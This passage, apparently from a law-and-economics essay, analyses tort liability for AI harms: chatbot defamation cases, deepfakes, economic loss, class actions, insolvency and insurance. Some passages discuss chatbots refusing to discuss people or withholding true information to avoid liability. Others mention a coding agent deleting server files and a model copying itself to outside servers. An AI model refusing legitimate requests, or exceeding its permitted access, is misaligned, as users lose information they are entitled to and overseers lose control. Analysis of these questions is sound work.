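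The premise is much more plausible for a fabricated criminal record, because an applicant's lost wages are fairly easy to calculate and juries already assign monetary values to distress.

### How much the firm can control

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes several ways, none of them perfect, that developers can make harmful output less likely. Testers can try to provoke harmful answers before release (red-teaming). Developers can also train the model on people's ratings of its answers, or have it look up and quote sources instead of composing an answer from patterns in its training data.

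Users also have a lot of control. Henderson and colleagues compare different requests about Brian Lee. If a user asks a chatbot about Lee and it describes a robbery he never committed, it has produced a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story about a robbery by Lee, the result is fiction, and anyone who passes it off as news should be responsible for that. A user may also retrain a model so thoroughly that its original developer has little influence over it. One person trained a model on hate speech from the message board 4chan and had it post there automatically.

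These examples narrow the premise but do not refute it. In the accident model, the firm only has to consider how its own care changes the expected harm. Care that prevents half of the false accusations is valuable even if users cause the rest.

### Missing plaintiffs and unprovable losses

Even where all three premises hold, the victims may have no claim for damages. Delaware's definition of defamation, which resembles other states' definitions, requires a false statement that refers to the plaintiff and reaches a third party. An insult about millions of people does not refer to any one of them, so none of them can sue for defamation.

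The colleague in the deepfake example is easy to identify, but defamation law still fits her case badly. Henderson and colleagues explain that a chatbot's answer counts as published once a third party receives it, so the image generator arguably published the picture to the man who requested it. But he knew it was fake, just as the user who asks for a story about Brian Lee knows it is fiction. Privacy law or a special statute may give her a claim, but only if she finds out about the picture.

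Victims of false accusations can have trouble proving a loss. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains that a Georgia court rejected the claim in May 2025 for three reasons: the journalist had not believed the statement, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. The lack of an award leaves little gap in deterrence here, because the journalist worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The same output could have done far more harm if an employer had read it and turned Walters down without telling him why.

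Defamation law partially remedies such losses. For some accusations, such as committing a crime, many states presume that the victim's reputation has suffered and allow damages without proof of a specific loss. This makes sense for deterrence because victims rarely find out that an accusation lost them a job. In *Starbuck*, Delaware's rule would excuse the plaintiff from proving such a loss. Google argued that the court should apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, which does not presume damages. The judge did not have to choose between the two states' laws because distress is enough in Tennessee and Starbuck had alleged it.

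Presumed damages have other limits. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that Walters asked for them, but he had admitted that he was unharmed. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that when a statement concerns a public matter, even a private person must prove "actual malice" to get them, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A jury that presumes a loss also has little evidence of its size, so its award could be well above or below the real harm. The presumption also doesn't help the insulted ethnic group, because no member can bring a claim.

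### The incentive not to know

Henderson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that rules about state of mind would protect most AI companies from liability for defamation, at least of public figures. A public figure has to prove actual malice to recover any damages, and courts generally look for knowledge about the particular statement. A company may know that its chatbot sometimes invents crimes without knowing that it is inventing one about a particular person. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, which Henderson and colleagues thought possible but uncertain.

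One concern is that liability based on what a company knew could discourage it from looking for its model's false statements. A company that studies these statements and trains the model to avoid them reduces the harm, but it also creates evidence that it knew about the problem, which a company that never looks does not. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, could have a similar effect. A company might keep its immunity if its system copies a website's encouragement of suicide word for word, but lose it if it trained the system to write something safer.

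One proposal would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI and hold a company liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce false statements. Companies that followed agreed best practices would be safe from suit. The proposal resembles a negligence rule, and its proponents rejected strict liability because they thought it could shut down the industry. They made a legal argument about companies' incentives and did not measure how any company behaved.

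Later rulings support parts of this analysis. In *Walters*, the court treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence for the company rather than against it. Goldman thinks the opinion implies that such efforts rule out actual malice altogether. He also points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. That could leave the legal standard well below the best level of care.

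The *Walters* court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Henderson and colleagues had expected such warnings to help a defendant only when they made the reader understand that a statement was false. The journalist already knew that ChatGPT made things up, so the case is consistent with their view. But if courts accepted warnings in every case, a company could escape liability with one line of text and would have little reason to improve the model.

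The Starbuck ruling of July 2026 gives companies a reason to respond to complaints. Starbuck says Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements in the lawsuit appeared. Judge Meghan Adams reasoned that if the letters identified those statements and the responsible people did nothing, this could be evidence of actual malice. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to accept his allegations as true. Google had also agreed to assume, for now, that AI output can be defamatory.

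### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech, and American courts have not settled whether it protects what a chatbot produces. In May 2025, a federal court declined to rule that it does in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that the court did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the decision, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out. In another case, OpenAI's opponents were still disputing a free-speech defence in October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

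Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs. The digital rights group EFF warns that without this protection, the government might ban chatbots that criticise it. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel in September 2026 that some of the choices developers make are expressive, but that it would be a mistake to treat either everything or nothing as speech.

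AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over demonstrably false and harmful statements about a real person. If an AI system fabricates a criminal record for someone, that person could still sue. Insults about a group are often opinions, which the First Amendment generally protects when people express them. If it protects AI output in the same way, companies would not be liable for those opinions, so increasing damages would not make them pay for the harm.

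### True statements that liability might suppress

A company can prevent its chatbot from making false accusations by stopping it from making any. Henderson and colleagues warn that broad liability could lead to chatbots that say only nice things about people, or refuse to discuss them. Such a chatbot might withhold the truth about a sexual predator or avoid painful parts of history when teaching a student.

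An invented example shows how this could make society worse off. A chatbot answers a million questions a year about people's criminal records, and 1,000 of its answers are false accusations that do $5,000 of harm each, or $5 million in total. The answers are worth $10 million to users and the people around them, but earn the company only $1 million. Checking each answer against court records would cost the company $600,000 and prevent 90% of the errors, leaving $500,000 of harm.

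With no liability, the company doesn't check, and society gains $5 million. Under strict liability with full damages, the company would lose $4 million without checks and $100,000 with them, so it stops answering and society gains nothing. Under a negligence rule that requires the checks, the company spends the $600,000 and keeps a profit of $400,000, and society gains $8.9 million. Strict liability does badly here because the company would pay for all the harm but collects only a tenth of the benefit. If it could charge users closer to what the answers are worth, it would make the checks and keep answering under strict liability too.

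The cost of defending lawsuits can also suppress true statements. The free speech group FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if the First Amendment did not protect AI output, people could use the unpredictability of litigation to make developers remove views they dislike. OpenAI won against Walters on every ground, but Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms defending it. A company facing many such claims might find it cheaper to block a person's name than to defend accurate statements about them.

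This objection is much weaker against liability for sexual deepfakes, because an image generator that does not make sexual pictures of real people without their consent withholds no true information about them.

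## Third-party and diffuse losses

People who neither buy nor use an AI product can often sue if it harms them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. They give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could injure pedestrians as well as the people in the car. But an injured pedestrian has an ordinary tort claim, so a carmaker that expects to pay such claims in full has as much reason to protect pedestrians as drivers.

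Courts may hesitate to hold a developer liable to third parties when a user has misused its system. Apart from that, third parties' losses mostly go uncompensated because they are purely financial, too small to justify a lawsuit, or impossible to trace to one firm.

### Purely financial loss

Under the economic loss rule, courts in common-law countries usually refuse damages for financial loss unless it follows from an injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, compare two workers who each lose a month's wages through somebody else's carelessness, one because he is injured and the other because the accident destroys his employer's building. The injured worker can recover the wages and the other normally can't, although the loss probably feels much the same to both.

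The rule can exclude a lot of harm. The California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) concerned a months-long leak at a gas storage site outside Los Angeles. According to the American Law Institute, the businesses that sued said the leak had displaced thousands of residents and badly hurt the local economy. They sought lost income but had suffered no injury or property damage, and the court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against purely economic losses. The same reasoning would probably defeat claims by the supplier's customers who lost a week's trade in the coding agent example.

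Judges have usually defended the rule by pointing to the number of possible claims. A builder who carelessly cuts a power cable could owe money to every business in the district. Gómez and Ruiz reply that many cases under the rule involve only one plaintiff, and that courts now handle suits with hundreds. For deterrence, a large number of victims is a reason for larger damages, as long as their losses are real and the suits don't cost more than they achieve.

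### Losses that are somebody else's gain

William Bishop gave the rule a better economic defence in 1982. He argued that much financial loss is not a cost to society, because somebody else gains what the victim loses.

Suppose an AI system that handles a shop's orders fails for a day. The shop loses $100 of sales, $80 of which go to its rivals. If goods cost every shop 60 cents per dollar of sales, the shop loses $40 of profit and its rivals gain $32, so sellers as a group lose $8. If customers lose another $5 because some have to shop elsewhere and others go without, the social harm is $13. Damages of $40 would make the AI firm pay about three times the harm it caused, which could lead it to spend too much on preventing outages. With no damages, it would pay nothing for a harm of $13. Bishop's argument therefore shows that full damages can be too high, but not that zero is right.

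The argument also assumes that rivals can step in. In July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million computers, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Many American airlines recovered the next day, but Delta took longer and cancelled about 7,000 flights. Once the other airlines were flying again, some of Delta's passengers could switch to them, so those airlines gained part of what Delta lost. Switching was harder on the first day, when several airlines were disrupted at once. Similarly, an AI failure that stops one shop may be mostly a transfer to its rivals, while a failure that stops every shop using the same model could leave nobody to serve the customers. The economic loss rule seems least justified for that kind of failure, which is also likely to do the most harm.

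Gómez and Ruiz accept Bishop's point for lost sales but don't think it explains the whole rule. A shop can recover sales lost to rivals if it owns its damaged premises, but not if it rents them. They also object that his argument would rule out damages for lost wages, even after a bodily injury. This objection seems too strong, because an injured worker's month of work is lost unless somebody who would otherwise have been idle does it.

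### Passing losses along by contract

Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop's many qualifications could obscure his main argument. As Gómez and Ruiz describe it, Rizzo's own explanation for barring suits over purely financial losses is that one lawsuit is cheaper than many. The bar gives people with such losses a reason to contract for compensation from the party with the physical damage, who can then recover the whole amount from whoever caused the accident. This preserves deterrence only if every contract in the chain passes the loss on.

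The lawsuits over the CrowdStrike outage show how a company can avoid paying for losses it causes to third parties. Travellers sued CrowdStrike for the cost of new flights, hotel rooms and missed work. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reported that a federal court dismissed the case because federal airline law overrides such claims. Another judge let some passengers pursue Delta, partly over refunds they had not received. Delta in turn sued CrowdStrike, but their contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the judge rejected Delta's arguments for avoiding the economic loss rule, which also stops a company from using tort law to get round its own contract. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company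 Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* explains that Delta can still pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. If those claims fail, CrowdStrike will probably never pay for most of the travellers' losses. An AI developer could get similar protection by capping its liability to deployers.

### Jobs lost to AI

The test for lost sales also applies to workers whom AI replaces, because their lost wages can differ from the social harm. Suppose a company replaces a translator it pays $50,000 a year with an AI system that does the same work for $10,000. If the translator finds another job that pays $35,000, and the new work is worth that much, the translator loses $15,000 a year, the company saves $40,000, and society gains $25,000. If the translator never works again, the translator loses $50,000 a year and society loses $10,000, because it spends that much on computing and gets no new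 work in return.

Losing a job also causes harms that are not transfers, including months spent looking for work, the cost of retraining, and distress. These belong in H even when the company gains more than the translator loses.

In this simple example, the company would make the right decision if it had to pay the translator's actual loss. It would pay $15,000 and switch to AI in the first case, and keep the translator in the second because $50,000 is more than it would save. The shop example is different because the rivals keep the gain, so the AI firm would have to pay for the loss without getting credit for the gain. In practice, a translator who was sure of compensation might not look very hard for another job. Tort law also doesn't generally treat replacing a worker with a cheaper method as a wrong, so the translator would usually have no claim. Someone could accept all of this and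 still object to who bears the loss, but that objection supports unemployment benefits or redistribution more than damages.

### Claims too small to bring

Suppose a faulty update to an AI heating controller wastes $20 of electricity in each of a million homes. The total harm is $20 million, but bringing a claim costs $500, so nobody sues and the firm pays for none of the harm. Unless it fears for its reputation, the firm has no financial reason to make a $2 million fix that would have prevented the whole loss. But if every household sued, they would spend $500 million to recover $20 million.

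A class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If the suit costs $3 million and succeeds, the firm pays $20 million, so the fix would have been worth making. The lawyers might take a quarter of the award, leaving $15 per household, but that doesn't weaken deterrence because the firm still pays the full $20 million.

Deterrence suffers if the firm gets back money that nobody claims. If one household in ten sends in a claim form, the firm might pay only $2 million plus legal fees. Courts have sometimes given the leftover money to organisations that work for the victims' interests (called cy pres). *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) describes this as exceptional and possibly short-lived, because of doubts about whether courts have the constitutional power to do it. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Frank v. Gaos* but sent the case back in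 2019 without answering it. A cheap settlement could also weaken deterrence. No household has enough at stake to watch the lawyers closely, and the lawyers may prefer a quick $5 million to a risky trial. The firm would then pay for a quarter of the harm.

Arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator, often one customer at a time, can rule out class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained about a charge of roughly $30 on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced the company's ban on class proceedings, although California's courts would have treated it as unfair. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a similar ban even though proving a claim would have cost far more than any one plaintiff could win. If the heating company's terms include such a clause, its covered share falls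 back to near zero. Liability may therefore protect strangers better than customers against small losses, because strangers never agreed to the terms and generally keep the right to a class action.

Public enforcers can fill some of this gap. A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company without signing up its customers one by one, and isn't bound by the customers' arbitration clauses. Ben-Shahar adds that a public scheme could charge a company for the harm it expected to do, without requiring each victim to prove an injury or dividing up the money. But agencies have limited staff and must choose their cases. If an agency pursued one deserving case in four and collected exactly the amount of the harm each time, firms would pay for a quarter of the harm on average.

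### Harm with no traceable source

A false claim about a medicine might begin in one chatbot's answer, spread through several websites, and reach a patient a year later through a different chatbot. The injured patient may be unable to show which company caused the harm. Other harms have no particular victim. As fake voices become common, people may hang up on genuine calls from their bank, but each fake adds very little to this distrust. Some of the distrust is useful because it protects people from fraud.

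Correlated errors are a different problem. If three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good borrowers and their mistakes are independent, only about 12 good borrowers in 100,000 are rejected by all three. If the lenders all use the same AI model and it makes the same mistakes each time, 5,000 are. Each lender's error rate is unchanged, so a court looking at one lender would see nothing new, even though most of the extra harm comes from the lenders' shared choice of model.

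Ben-Shahar argues that private lawsuits are poorly suited to protecting public goods, such as clean air, that everybody shares and nobody owns. The article is about personal data, which it compares to industrial pollution. The fitness app Strava showed its users' workouts on a public map, and clusters of exercise in places like the Sahara revealed secret American military sites. That harmed national security rather than any particular runner. If a political campaign used Facebook data to spread lies, the voters it persuaded may have been happy with their votes, and the harm was to the election. Contracts don't solve the problem, because people give up their data for little in return when the damage falls on others.

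Even when a data leak hurts particular people, they have trouble proving which company caused the harm. A thief may use someone's details years later, after several companies have leaked them, and no single company is more likely than not to be the source. Strict liability would not help, because the victim would still have to prove causation. Most American courts have also treated the risk of future identity theft as too speculative to sue over, sometimes even when victims had paid to monitor their accounts.

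Ben-Shahar's public charge would avoid this problem of proof. The article gives an average loss from identity theft of about $1,500 and a chance of perhaps 14–30% that someone with an exposed social security number becomes a victim. That makes the charge $210–450 per person, or $30–64 billion for the Equifax breach, which exposed 143 million people. This seems much too high, given that Ben-Shahar also cites an estimate of $16.8 billion for all identity fraud in the United States in a year. The calculation counts thefts that would have happened anyway, so several companies could pay for the same ones. Ben-Shahar does say that all the companies' payments together should equal the total harm. But if a rough calculation can be this far off for identity theft, which has fairly good statistics, a charge for lost trust would be little better than a guess.

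Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability suits AI better than it suits carbon pollution. Regulators can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory, so a tax makes more sense than lawsuits. With AI, Weil argues, it is hard to measure in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, but easier to trace harm to a particular system afterwards. This is plausible for a coding agent that deletes files on a server, at least if someone kept the logs. It may also be true of the three lenders, since all their shared errors come from one model.

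Weil accepts that tort law can't handle disinformation or election interference. Weil also doesn't think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if it released a model openly, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and released a system that caused harm. So Weil and Ben-Shahar largely agree about which harms lawsuits miss. It is unclear how much of the harm from AI is of that kind, and neither offers an estimate.

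### Dividing liability among possible sources

Courts can make firms pay without identifying a single culprit. Proportional liability, which Stremitzer and Tabbach favour for a single careless firm, can also split a loss among several. Suppose three companies' chatbots cause $100 million of harm through false medical claims, and no patient can tell which chatbot was responsible. Company A caused 60% of the harm, B caused 25% and C caused 15%. If a court held a company liable only when it was more likely than not responsible, A would pay the whole $100 million and the others nothing. If no company had caused more than half the harm, none would pay. Under proportional liability, A pays $60 million, B pays $25 million and C pays $15 million, so each pays for the harm it did and has the right incentive to prevent more.

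This works only if courts know the probabilities and are willing to use them. Ben-Shahar cites *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a Massachusetts court held that statistics alone could not prove a bus company's role in an accident.

Courts can use market share in place of the probabilities, as they did for the makers of DES, but a company that makes its own product safer then gets only part of the resulting reduction in liability. With ten companies of equal size, it would get only a tenth, which leaves it little reason to be careful. Market-share liability can do much better at discouraging companies from selling too much. If all the products are equally dangerous, a company that sells 10% more pays for 10% more harm, which is what it adds.

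AI models are also less alike than different companies' versions of the same drug. A court could adjust each developer's share for how often its model makes mistakes in independent tests. This would restore much of the incentive for care, though a developer might find it easier to do well on the tests than to make fewer mistakes in real use. Ben-Shahar suggests a similar statute for data leaks, which would divide the total according to how much data each company released and how weak its security was. None of these methods helps much with lost trust, because nobody knows the total to be divided.

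### A model of external breach losses

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models what a firm does when outsiders bear part of the loss from a cyberattack on its AI systems. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d.

Here θ is how capable the AI is and μ is how well prepared the firm is to use it. The first two terms are the benefit of deployment minus the growing cost of fitting AI into the business. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is what a breach costs the firm, where λ is how severe breaches are in the firm's industry. More capable AI makes a breach worse because Choi assumes that firms give it wider access to their systems before they have strengthened their controls to match.

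A breach also causes outsiders a loss e times as large as the firm's own. If e is 1, the firm bears half the total loss. The best outcome for society is the one the firm would choose if λ were multiplied by 1 + e, so strict liability with full damages would in principle produce it.

Choi's illustration for financial services sets θ and μ at 2, λ at 1.25 and e at 1. The formulas then give these results:

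| | Firm's choice | Best for society | Best if a regulator controls only deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, α | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Security spending per unit of deployment | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Chance of a breach | 63% | 45% | 63% |

Without the risk of attack, the firm would choose a deployment level of 4, so the risk already reduces its deployment substantially. It still deploys more than three times the optimal amount and spends less than half the optimal amount on protecting each unit. A regulator that can limit deployment but can't improve security has to set a lower limit than one that can do both, because each unit stays as dangerous as before.

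The direction of this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since outsiders share the losses from AI but none of the benefits. The size of the gap depends on numbers that Choi chose for illustration. The values of λ come from IBM's figures for average breach costs by industry, but the values of e are not based on data. The model also has only one firm, a single period, and attackers who don't adapt. Choi notes that the model leaves out improvements AI might make to a firm's defences, which could narrow the gap. Bishop's point about transfers applies here too. If a breach at one bank sends its customers to another for a week, the second bank's extra profit should be subtracted from the external loss, and the best level of deployment would be closer to what the firm chooses.

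## Losses larger than the developer can pay

A bank's customers might prove all their losses from a breach and win in court, but still go unpaid because the firm that owes them has run out of money. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) study how this possibility changes a firm's behavior before any accident. A firm can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to treat a disaster that would just bankrupt it differently from one twenty times worse.

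### A firm with $10 billion

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and no insurance. It is strictly liable for a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $200 billion of harm. Expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million, which is 1% of everything it has. The table shows what different precautions would be worth per year.

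| Precaution | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the harm from $200 billion to $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Cut the harm from $200 billion to $6 billion | $1.94 billion | $40 million |
| Cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% | $1 billion | $50 million |

A system for shutting down every copy of a model within an hour might cut the harm to $50 billion. The firm would lose its $10 billion either way, so it wouldn't pay anything for the system. Containment has financial value to the firm only if it brings the harm below $10 billion. More testing before release might halve the chance of the disaster, and the firm would pay up to $50 million for that, a twentieth of its value to society. A firm like this will therefore tend to neglect containment even more than prevention.

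Shavell found that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause also does too much of the risky activity. The firm has a cost advantage over richer competitors because it expects to pay less in damages. A rival with $100 billion and the same technology would expect to pay $1 billion a year for the same risk.

People who misuse AI usually have far less money than the firms that make it. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of terrorists who use an AI system to build a chemical or biological weapon. The threat of damages won't deter them, so liability can reduce this risk only by giving the developer a reason to prevent the misuse.

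The basic model probably understates what a successful company's owners have to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the model counts current assets but not future profits. If the developer's shares are worth $100 billion because investors expect it to grow, bankruptcy would cost its shareholders $100 billion rather than $10 billion. They would then want it to spend up to $500 million a year to halve the chance of disaster. Victims could recover some of that value if the company kept operating under new owners, but a company whose AI model had just done $200 billion of harm would probably be worth much less.

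The prospect of future profits can also lead a firm to take less care. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from an accident or from poor sales. If poor sales are the bigger threat, the firm takes even less care than the basic model predicts, because spending on safety makes it more likely to go bankrupt. Trout thinks this fits AI startups that lose money and have to keep growing to satisfy investors.

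### When a firm takes too much care

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a firm near insolvency can also be too careful. If the firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to the victims, so they in effect pay for part of that care.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion faces a 50% chance of an accident that would do $12 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $1.3 billion would cut the chance to 40%. That prevents only $1.2 billion of expected harm, so society would be better off without the precaution. But the firm would buy it. Without the precaution, the firm has a 50% chance of losing everything, so it expects to keep $5 billion on average. With the precaution, it has a 60% chance of keeping $8.7 billion, which is worth $5.22 billion on average.

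Beard's effect nearly disappears when accidents are rare. In the $200 billion example, the most the firm would pay to halve the chance of an accident rises only from $50 million to about $50.3 million. Trout notes that the effect also doesn't apply to precautions that reduce the size of an accident but not its likelihood. It could still matter for a firm that already expects ruinous claims.

### What developers and insurers could pay

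Trout asked whether AI developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which seems to be about the most insurance any one company can buy. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, so they could almost certainly pay. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but much of that value lay in software and staff, which creditors can't easily sell. Trout thought both companies might be able to raise the money if investors didn't panic.

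Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and warns in the filing (an S-1) that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was less than a tenth of Trout's $20 billion, so a company's actual coverage can be far below the most it could theoretically buy. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. After a disaster, the holders of those indemnities could compete with injured third parties for the same money.

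Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion in the AI industry, partly because $20 billion is not much for the largest firms. That is a sensible test of whether compulsory insurance would add much to what those firms can pay, but a poor test of whether they could pay for the worst disasters. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers accidents that would cause trillions of dollars in damage and bankrupt even the richest developers.

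A developer's assets may be larger or smaller than the insurance it can buy. Alphabet could pay for a $50 billion loss, which is more than insurers would cover, so it has a reason to prevent the whole loss. A startup with $5 billion could not pay, and even with $20 billion of insurance it could cover only half. Weil and colleagues expect some AI disasters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if a system that controls critical infrastructure fails. Such losses would exceed both the assets and the available insurance of many developers.

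Some disasters would leave no court to award damages. Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If everybody dies or the legal system collapses, the developer pays nothing under any liability rule, however rich or well insured it is. Its managers still have some reason to be careful because they could die too, but their own lives are a tiny part of the harm.

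Trout argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that they share causes. This seems reasonable for precautions such as stopping a model from copying itself to outside servers. The argument is less convincing if a developer can avoid insurable accidents with cheap fixes that would not work on a more capable system. Weil and colleagues would instead use punitive damages to make developers pay for uninsurable risks.

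### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

In an earlier example, a firm took care under a negligence rule even though it could pay only a quarter of the harm. Ramakrishnan uses a similar argument against strict liability for AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a disaster bankrupts the developer either way, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that a developer who chose the safer release took reasonable care, and the developer would then owe nothing.

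The same reasoning applies to the shutdown system. If courts required it, a firm with $10 billion would expect to lose $100 million a year without the system and would owe nothing with it. The system would go from being worthless to the firm to being worth up to $100 million a year.

Ramakrishnan also gives an example in which the developer has $5 billion and a disaster would do $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds the option of having no programme and shows the expected costs in millions of dollars.

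| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one, which costs it 60 in all. If courts required the advanced programme and excused any developer that had it from liability, the developer would comply, because complying would cost it only 50. That would cut the total cost to society from 2,010 to 1,050.

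Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is much too small. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs an extra 150 and saves at most 25 in expected payments, whatever the court decides. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one instead. Negligence works better than strict liability here only if courts require less than the ideal level of care, as in Ganuza and Gomez's model of injurers with limited assets.

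The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. If a developer pays only for disasters that its carelessness caused, it is liable only for the half percentage point of risk added by choosing the basic programme over the required advanced one. Its expected payment falls to 25 and its total cost to 35, so it no longer complies. The advantage remains in the trillion-dollar example, because the careless release causes an extra $4 trillion of damage, which is still enough to bankrupt the developer. Near insolvency, then, the case for negligence seems stronger for precautions that make a disaster smaller than for those that make it less likely.

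The liability rule may also affect how much influence lawyers have over a company's safety decisions. Ramakrishnan suggests that under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its managers that following the best safety practices will help protect the company from bankruptcy. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so more of these decisions could be left to businesspeople and programmers.

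Weil defends strict liability by arguing that some AI failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. A negligence claim then fails because the court cannot identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is good for a model that is clearly too dangerous to release, but weaker for one whose benefits seem to justify the risk, because a court would probably excuse the developer and leave it with no reason to consider the remaining harm.

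### How premiums can restore incentives

Much of the objection to strict liability would disappear if developers had enough insurance. Suppose the developer with $10 billion had to insure for the full $200 billion, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $2 billion a year. The shutdown system would reduce it by $1.5 billion, and halving the chance of disaster would reduce it by $1 billion. The developer would then have the right incentive to take both precautions, even though it has only $10 billion to lose.

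The developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily. It would pay $2 billion a year to cover a risk that costs it only $100 million, because most of the insurance money would go to victims it could not have paid itself. This is the main economic argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

The insurance that companies can buy would help much less. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would pay a premium of $200 million and still have its own $10 billion at risk. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $150 million a year to it, three times as much as without insurance. But the shutdown system would be worth nothing to the developer, because even a $50 billion disaster would use up the insurance and bankrupt it.

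Insurance can also make a firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell how careful the developer is, the premium gives the developer no more incentive to take care than the fixed payments into a compensation fund described earlier. Without insurance, the developer would have paid $50 million to halve the chance of disaster, so compulsory insurance would have made it less careful.

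One alternative is to make firms hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout notes that economic models tend to favour asset requirements when a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls how much harm the accident does. An asset requirement avoids moral hazard because the firm still has its own money at risk. But it could keep out small developers, including careful ones.

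### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers can limit moral hazard by charging safer customers less, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing cover to those without particular safeguards. Many cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use a second login step. Insurers can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules, as American car insurers did for airbags. In a study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored.

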